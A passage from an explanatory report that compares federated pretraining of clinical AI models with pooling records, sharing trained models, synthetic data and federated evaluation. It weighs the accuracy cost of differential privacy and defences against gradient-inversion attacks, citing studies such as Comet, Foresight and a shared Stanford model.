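Pretraining reduces the loss of accuracy, because a model that has already learned the features of chest X-rays has less to learn from noisy gradients. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, using a network of 49.5 million parameters. They pretrained it on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess, once without differential privacy and once with it at ε = 7.93. They then fine-tuned both versions, and three alternatives, on each of five other collections. The table gives the average ROC-AUC.

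| Starting point | Fine-tuned without privacy | Fine-tuned with ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled photographs (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, with ε = 7.93 | 0.844 | 0.772 |

Protecting the privacy of patients in the pretraining data lowered performance by 0.027 when the later fine-tuning was not private and by 0.049 when it was. The privately pretrained model still beat DINOv3, a free model trained on photographs, by 0.040 under strict private fine-tuning, but DINOv3 did better by 0.013 when fine-tuning was not private. A hospital that plans to fine-tune without privacy protections may therefore gain nothing by choosing a privately pretrained X-ray model over DINOv3.

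The experiment favoured the two chest X-ray models, which had already learned to recognise the five findings tested and used a lower learning rate than the other models in private fine-tuning. Their pretraining was also supervised and centralised, so a general model that learns without labels could lose more or less accuracy. The privacy guarantee covers each image rather than each patient.

LoRA adapters further reduced the loss from strict privacy. On the two collections where the researchers tried them, the adapters roughly halved the loss for the model pretrained normally on X-rays, from 0.038 to 0.018 on one and from 0.055 to 0.025 on the other. With ε of at most 1, the average ROC-AUC at a hospital excluded from fine-tuning was 0.765 for that model, 0.706 for the privately pretrained one and 0.673 for DINOv3.

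Privacy protections have reduced accuracy more for text. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes had an F1 score of 0.52 without privacy protections. The best private version scored about 0.26 at ε = 2, and another method reached 63% of the non-private score at ε = 6. This study was not federated either.

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) simulated a federation by treating five care units at Beth Israel Deaconess as separate hospitals. Adding differential privacy to a small model that predicts death in hospital barely changed its ROC-AUC, from 0.898 to 0.896, but lowered its PR-AUC from 0.255 to 0.215. Training with differential privacy took 4.1 times as long because it requires computing and clipping a separate gradient for every example.

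The same amount of noise gave the five units very different protection. The emergency department, by far the largest, had an ε of 1.19, while the labour and delivery unit had 9.12 (a lower ε means stronger protection). A small hospital in a federation must accept weaker protection for its patients or add more noise than its partners.

Those figures probably overstate the protection, because the guarantee covers each training example separately and one patient could influence many examples. Before adding noise, Tertulino balanced most units' data with synthetic patients made by blending real ones. Some patients also had several admissions.

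Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy cost of differential privacy in federated pretraining of a clinical model. The three-hospital experiment on intensive care records would be a good place to start, because each adult contributes only one stay and the hospitals are large.

### Do small patient groups lose most?

Differential privacy should harm rare groups most. Suppose a batch of 1,000 patients includes two with a rare disease, and each patient's gradient is clipped to a maximum norm of C. Those two patients can contribute at most 2C to the combined gradient, while the other 998 can contribute up to 998C. The added noise is the same size for both groups, so it obscures the rare disease first. Clipping helps stop the model from memorising a patient with a rare disease, but it also limits what the model can learn about the disease from that patient.

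Results for rare conditions fit this. In the study by Ziller and colleagues, liver tumours became impossible to outline at privacy levels where the liver itself was still fairly clear. In Tertulino's experiment, where about 2% of patients died, PR-AUC fell much more than ROC-AUC. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that noise reduces recall among high-risk heart patients.

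The evidence on age and sex is mixed. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) found that private training lowered accuracy but largely did not widen the gaps between patients of different ages, sexes or levels of other illness. In the 2026 chest X-ray study, patients aged 70 and over usually had the lowest accuracy. Strict privacy widened the average gap between the best and worst age groups from 0.039 to 0.044 for the model pretrained normally on X-rays, and from 0.061 to 0.072 for the privately pretrained one. The gap narrowed for models starting from random parameters, but only because they did little better than guessing in every age group. A federation should therefore report accuracy for its worst-served group as well as the gap.

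### Defences aimed only at gradient inversion

Some defences alter the updates just enough to stop attackers from reconstructing the training data. Du and colleagues tested four of them in a simulated federation of 100 participants, using small everyday photographs. Rounding each value in the update to 2 bits stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 5% in one of the main tests. It would also make uploads 16 times smaller than 32-bit values would. Clipping alone had almost no effect on the attacks, even when it badly damaged the model.

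Defences for medical images can add noise selectively. Jiang, Ma and Yang have each hospital train an imitation attacker to predict which parts of an image a real attacker could recover. The hospital then adds noise to those parts of its training images, but less where the diagnosis depends on them. On chest X-rays, this lowered the structural similarity between the attacker's reconstructions and the original images by 0.2. The model's F1 score was within 1% of the scores with competing defences, but this does not show how much accuracy it lost compared with no defence.

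Ren and Zhang add noise only at right angles to the gradient. For the gradient (3, 4), they could add (−8, 6) to get (−5, 10). The altered gradient still moves the model as far in the original direction, so training can continue. They prove that ordinary differential privacy noise can instead leave a lasting gap between the trained model and the best one, and that the upper limit on this gap grows with the square of the noise level.

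An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, may defeat all of these defences. The attacker can apply the same rounding or deletion to the guessed images' gradients before comparing them with the hospital's update. Jiang, Ma and Yang describe an existing attack that imitates defences in this way, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that stronger adversaries have got past gradient masking. Ren and Zhang measure safety by how far the altered gradient lies from the true one. Multiplying every gradient by ten would pass that test, but an attacker could undo it by dividing by ten. Ren and Zhang's random noise is much harder to undo, but their proof does not cover an attacker who allows for it.

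These defences can still be worth using. Du and colleagues found that simple defences worked even when their tests included an attack designed to get past altered gradients. But a federation can claim only that its defence stopped the attacks it tested, while the limits set by differential privacy also cover attacks not yet invented.

### Which attackers each protection stops

The table assumes that the hospitals have set up each protection correctly and use it alone.

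| Protection | Curious server | Hospital colluding with the server | Outsider holding the finished model | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Sees only the total | They learn the total of the other hospitals' updates | No protection | None beyond rounding |
| Homomorphic encryption | Sees only encrypted updates | Can decrypt every update if all hospitals share one key | No protection | None beyond rounding |
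| Trusted hardware | Sees only the average, if the hardware is secure | They learn the total of the other hospitals' updates | No protection | None |
| Patient-level differential privacy, with noise added at each hospital | Limited by ε | Limited by ε | Limited by ε | Small with large datasets, severe with small ones |
| Hospital-level differential privacy, with noise added by the server | No protection, because it sees the raw updates | No protection | Limited by ε, for a whole hospital's data | Severe with few hospitals |
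| Defences aimed only at gradient inversion | Stop known attacks, but perhaps not adaptive ones | Same as for the server alone | No guarantee | Often small |

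## When is federated pretraining better than pooling the data or sharing a trained model?

Federated pretraining makes most sense when hospitals cannot pool their records and no existing model suits their patients. Hospitals that can pool their records usually get equal or slightly better accuracy with less engineering. If a suitable model already exists, a hospital can get most of the benefit by downloading it and training it further on its own records. Hospitals can also test a finished model together, which costs far less than training one together.

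### Pooling 118 million patients

Epic, an American company that makes hospital record software, hosts Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 118 million of those patients to pretrain Comet, a set of three models that predict the next event in a record. The training data held 115 billion events, or about 975 per patient.

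Cosmos links each patient's records from different health systems into one history. A federation would normally treat someone who visits two member hospitals as two people, each with a partial history. The contributing systems also all use Epic's software, which should make it much easier to match codes between hospitals.

Comet can make predictions without any labelled patients. It generates many possible futures for a patient and counts how often an event occurs. If heart failure appears in 3 of 60 simulated futures, the predicted risk is 5%. For readmission within 30 days, the largest model had a ROC-AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model trained for that task alone. For predicting new cases of six diseases in the general population, the largest model beat the specialised models on PR-AUC for all six, but on ROC-AUC for only one. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting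 complications in patients treated for high cholesterol.

Accuracy generally rose with size across the three models, which have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. Waxler and colleagues also trained many smaller models to find the best model size and number of training tokens for a given amount of computing, C. The best size grew as C^0.520 and the best number of tokens as C^0.512, so quadrupling the computing about doubles both. The best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 76.9-million-parameter model of Burkhart and colleagues would need about 77 billion tokens, roughly 360 times as many as their three hospitals' pooled records contain. The small gain from pooling in that study is therefore weak evidence about what pooling can do at the scale of Cosmos.

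But the Comet results don't show that adding hospitals improves a model. Waxler and colleagues varied the size of the model and the amount of training, not the number of hospitals, and the largest model's 1.7 trillion training tokens were about 11 passes through the same records. All the test patients also came from Cosmos, so the results may not hold at hospitals that use other health record software.

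Sun and colleagues tested this more directly and found a small effect. They pretrained one model on 100 million tokens of American records repeated 60 times, and another with Taiwanese records in place of half the repeats. The average ROC-AUC on American patients was 0.910 for the first and 0.912 for the second. Pretraining on Taiwanese records alone gave 0.898, and no pretraining gave 0.884.

Nobody seems to have tried federated pretraining at Comet's scale, but computing power would not prevent it. At the GPU speeds that Sun and colleagues estimate, the largest model would take about 90,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, or roughly 290 hours for each of the 310 health systems.

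### The dispute over Foresight

*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* lists privacy rules, institutional policy and the cost of building a central store as barriers to pooling hospital data. A project in England had problems even though a central store already existed.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the Foresight model on de-identified records from about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events per person, far fewer than in Cosmos, and the team calls the data "broad but shallow". They trained it inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can work on records but cannot take them out. The trained model also stays there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied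 the computing power without access to the data or the model.

In a secure environment, as in a federation, researchers train the model where the data are stored, but the data are already in one place. No hospital sends out updates that an attacker could study, and researchers can open the record that caused an error.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had objected that nobody told it GP records collected for Covid-19 research were being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, and NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that its data protection officer would review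 the project. Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, warned that advances in AI would suffer without patients' trust (RCGP, 2025).

medConfidential (2025), a campaign group, complained to the Information Commissioner that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it decided to use the data. The dispute continued after the team published a preprint in 2026. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group writes that the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not requested the checks needed to release any before the pause. It also argues that the model may contain patient data, and that researchers should take new medical knowledge out of the environment and leave the model inside.

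The doctors objected to the purpose of the training rather than its location, so federated training on the same records without the GPs' knowledge would have drawn the same complaint. Federated training would have been harder to do without their knowledge, though, because each member of a federation has to run the training itself. Each GP practice in England legally controls its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). A federation of practices would give each one a veto, but it would need thousands of agreements and machines.

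Mistrust can also shrink a pooled dataset. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 60,000 extra opt-outs from NHS data sharing in four months, which the minister blamed on mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies software to the NHS. That is about 0.1% of 57 million people, but the loss could matter if those who leave differ from those who stay.

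A country could also pool its records in one secure environment and federate with other countries' environments. HDR UK, the UK's national institute for health data research, lists projects on linking secure environments and on deciding when a trained model may leave one. With only two or three environments in the federation, though, secure aggregation would hide little about each one's model updates.

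### Passing on a trained model

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a simpler alternative in which one hospital trains a model and others download it. Stanford Medicine had pretrained the model on the records of 2.57 million patients and published its 141 million parameters. The researchers tested it on records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

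At each hospital, they first used the Stanford model unchanged, then continued its pretraining on local records with the same task of predicting the next event. For both versions, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's representation of each patient, using local outcomes. They compared these versions with LightGBM trained on the same outcomes and with a model pretrained from scratch at the hospital. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC over eight tasks, such as predicting death, a long stay or a dangerously low sodium level.

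| Model | SickKids | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on local records | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.826 |
| Stanford model, pretrained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| Pretrained from scratch on local records | 0.899 | 0.848 |
| The other hospital's model, unchanged | 0.851 | 0.782 |
| The other hospital's model, pretrained further on local records | 0.886 | 0.820 |

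After further pretraining, the Stanford model did about as well as one pretrained from scratch and clearly better than LightGBM. Without further pretraining, its lead over LightGBM could have been due to chance. The SickKids model, trained in a children's hospital, was a much less useful starting model. It did worse than LightGBM on Beth Israel's adult patients until the researchers trained it further.

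Further pretraining also needed 60% to 90% less local data. With 10% of SickKids' pretraining records or 40% of Beth Israel's, the adapted Stanford model was statistically indistinguishable from a local model trained on all of that hospital's pretraining records. These samples were still large, at roughly 160,000 and 116,000 patients. Further pretraining also shortened pretraining time by 70% at SickKids and 58% at Beth Israel.

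One transfer is enough because the parameters already contain what the model learned from the first hospital's records. The second hospital copies about 564 MB once, trains alone and sends nothing back. Over 150 federated rounds, the same model would generate 169 GB of traffic per hospital, since the server has to keep combining the copies before they diverge. But with a single transfer, training at SickKids doesn't improve the model at Stanford or anywhere else. A hospital could send its adapted model back for averaging, but that would be the start of federated training.

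A hospital that receives a trained model also has to use the first hospital's vocabulary. The Stanford model drops any code outside its list of 65,536, and it processed 51% fewer events at SickKids and 31% fewer at Beth Israel than the local models did. Hospitals that pretrain together can agree on a list that covers the codes they all use.

### Sharing synthetic records

Hospitals can also train a generator together and use the synthetic records it produces. FedEHR-Gen, developed by Bai and colleagues, does this in two stages. In the first, each hospital trains an encoder that compresses thousands of yes-or-no entries, for each time step of a record, into a short list of numbers. Encoders trained separately can put the same features in different positions. For example, the first number might describe kidney function and the second breathing at hospital A, while hospital B has the reverse.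 Plain averaging would mix kidney function with breathing, so the server first reorders each hospital's features to match a reference.

In the second stage, the hospitals train a generator on these compressed records. The server gives less weight to hospitals whose records differ from the others'. Each hospital uses its own decoder to turn the generated numbers into records.

Bai and colleagues tested this in a simulated federation of five American hospitals, with one set of patients for predicting acute respiratory failure and another for predicting death. The table gives R², which measures how closely the synthetic records match the real ones (higher is better), and the risk that an attacker could tell whose records trained the generator (lower is better).

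| Generator | R², respiratory failure | R², death | Membership risk, respiratory failure | Membership risk, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.768 | 0.712 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| FedAvg | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.262 | 0.317 |
| FedEHR-Gen | 0.721 | 0.701 | 0.236 | 0.251 |

The FedAvg generator produced less realistic records than the pooled one and leaked more. On the death data, its membership risk was 60% higher than the pooled generator's. FedEHR-Gen's was 27% higher, although Bai and colleagues describe it as comparable to pooled training. One possible reason for the higher risk is that each hospital trains on far fewer patients than a pooled model does, so its copy can fit individual patients more closely. Keeping the records at the hospitals did not make the synthetic data safer to release. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that FedEHR-Gen has no formal privacy guarantee. *Generative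 clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026), however, reports that generators of this general kind preserve privacy when they learn from a moderate number of patients.

The synthetic records were useful as a supplement to real ones. When hospitals added an equal number of synthetic records, the PR-AUC for predicting death was 0.41 with FedEHR-Gen and 0.34 with FedAvg. Pooled real records still gave the best predictions. The study also offers some of the clearer evidence that more hospitals help. As the federation grew from 2 hospitals to 20, the PR-AUC for respiratory failure at ten outside hospitals rose from about 0.15 to between 0.20 and 0.22.

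### Testing a model at many hospitals

In federated evaluation, a developer sends a finished model to each hospital, which runs it on its own patients and returns only the scores. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that getting AI into routine cancer care depends less on more capable models than on solving problems such as inconsistent evidence and incompatible data, partly through rigorous validation. If this is also true of other clinical models, hospitals may gain more from testing models together than from training them together. Testing costs less, can start sooner, and exposes a model's failures at new hospitals before doctors rely on it.

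The case for testing is strong for health records. A single test in Chicago showed that Boston's classifier for intensive care admission did not work there. Each hospital downloads the model once and needs only enough computing power to run it. Testing is also the only way to learn how a model performs at hospitals that took no part in training.

Hospitals still have to convert their records to the model's format and know their patients' outcomes. Testing also doesn't fix the failures it finds. The scores can reveal something about a patient when they are based on very few cases. If one patient out of 101 died and the hospital reports a ROC-AUC of 0.98, the model gave that patient a higher risk than 98 of the 100 survivors. A federation can avoid this by withholding any score based on only a few cases.

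### A small hospital joining a network

A hospital with 300 intensive care stays a year would need about ten years of records before local pretraining caught up with a shared model. Downloading a suitable model is the best first step. At SickKids, the unchanged Stanford model was significantly better than models pretrained locally on up to 1% of the hospital's pretraining records, or about 16,000 patients.

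Most of the work is converting the records and finding enough labelled patients. Guo and colleagues report that with only 128 examples, normally half with the outcome and half without, the adapted Stanford model matched LightGBM trained on all the labels. But if its death rate matched Beth Israel's 3.6%, this hospital would need about 1,800 admissions, or six years, to collect 64 deaths. Collecting 64 cases of very low sodium would take about 7,300 admissions. Guo and colleagues also tuned their classifiers on a full-sized validation set, which a small hospital would not have.

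Federation becomes more attractive when no available model suits a hospital's patients, such as when a children's hospital can find only models trained on adults. In *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy*, the two small heart clinics in a federation gained 3.2% and 2.8% in F1 score over their own models. But a small hospital's patients bear more of the privacy risk in a federation, because each update reflects only a few of them. If the hospital only downloads a model, the risk falls on the patients whose records trained it.

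### A large centre with plenty of data

A large hospital has much less to gain. In the intensive care study, even pooling three hospitals' records barely improved on training at one. At the largest site in the heart federation, the federated model's F1 score was within 0.5% of that of the site's own model. Federating reduced accuracy for one large X-ray collection. On this evidence, a large hospital should train on its own records, perhaps starting from a public model to save computing time, and ask other hospitals to test the result.

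*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a prediction model that 25 centres trained together, with a personalised version for each. The mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.845 for models trained alone to 0.872, the same as with pooled training. Performance improved at 24 of the 25 centres, and the spread between centres narrowed, which suggests that the weaker ones gained most. The researchers trained a pooled model for comparison, so they must have had access to all the records in one place.

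*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) presents the benefit of federation mainly as help for under-resourced hospitals, which could learn from data-rich ones and narrow health disparities. This is a good reason for a public funder to pay for a federation, but a weaker reason for a data-rich hospital to join if it competes with the other members. The paper also warns that a malicious member could poison the shared model, which matters to a large centre that already has a good model of its own.

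Cosmos gives health systems a stronger incentive to contribute, since only those that contribute data can use the data or the tools built on it. A federation could also restrict its finished model to contributors, but FedAvg gives every member the full model in every round, including members that add very little. The members could agree to require a minimum contribution or to charge hospitals that only want the model.

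The best incentive for a large centre to join may be the chance to test its model on other members' patients. It cannot show from its own records that the model works elsewhere, but smaller hospitals can test it on their patients with little burden. In return, the centre can contribute its training data or just share its model. If it trains with the others, its patients take on some privacy risk for a small gain in accuracy, although each of them influences an update less than a patient at a small hospital does.

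### A rare disease spread over many sites

A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 10 patients in a health system that covers a million people, 570 in Foresight's data and 1,180 in Comet's. No single hospital can train a useful model for it, and sharing one hospital's model would not help, because that model would have learned from too few patients. This was one of the stated reasons for using national data for Foresight. Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the project, told King's College London that research often excludes rare diseases and minority groups.

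If the hospitals can get permission, pooling is the strongest option when each has only a few patients. Forty hospitals with five patients each would move only 200 records, and experts could check every diagnosis in one place. Permission should also be easier to get for one stated purpose than for a general model. However, the privacy risk to patients is high because their records are unusual.

If pooling is impossible, the evidence favours federated training on labelled cases, starting from a pretrained model. The 71-site glioblastoma study shows that this can work, though it had far more patients than would be available for most rare diseases. General pretraining would help less, because only about one in 100,000 of the events the model learns from would come from patients with the rare disease.

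Federation protects patients with a rare disease less well than it protects others. If each hospital has only five such patients, each update reveals a lot about a few people, so the hospitals would need secure aggregation. Differential privacy would probably protect the patients but also keep the model from learning about the disease. A server that gives less weight to unusual hospitals, as FedEHR-Gen's does, could also discount the specialist centre that treats most of the cases.

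İlgen and colleagues point out that for rare genetic variants in cancer, doctors often lack laboratory evidence of what a variant does, and neither a larger collection of patient data nor a better model can replace that evidence.
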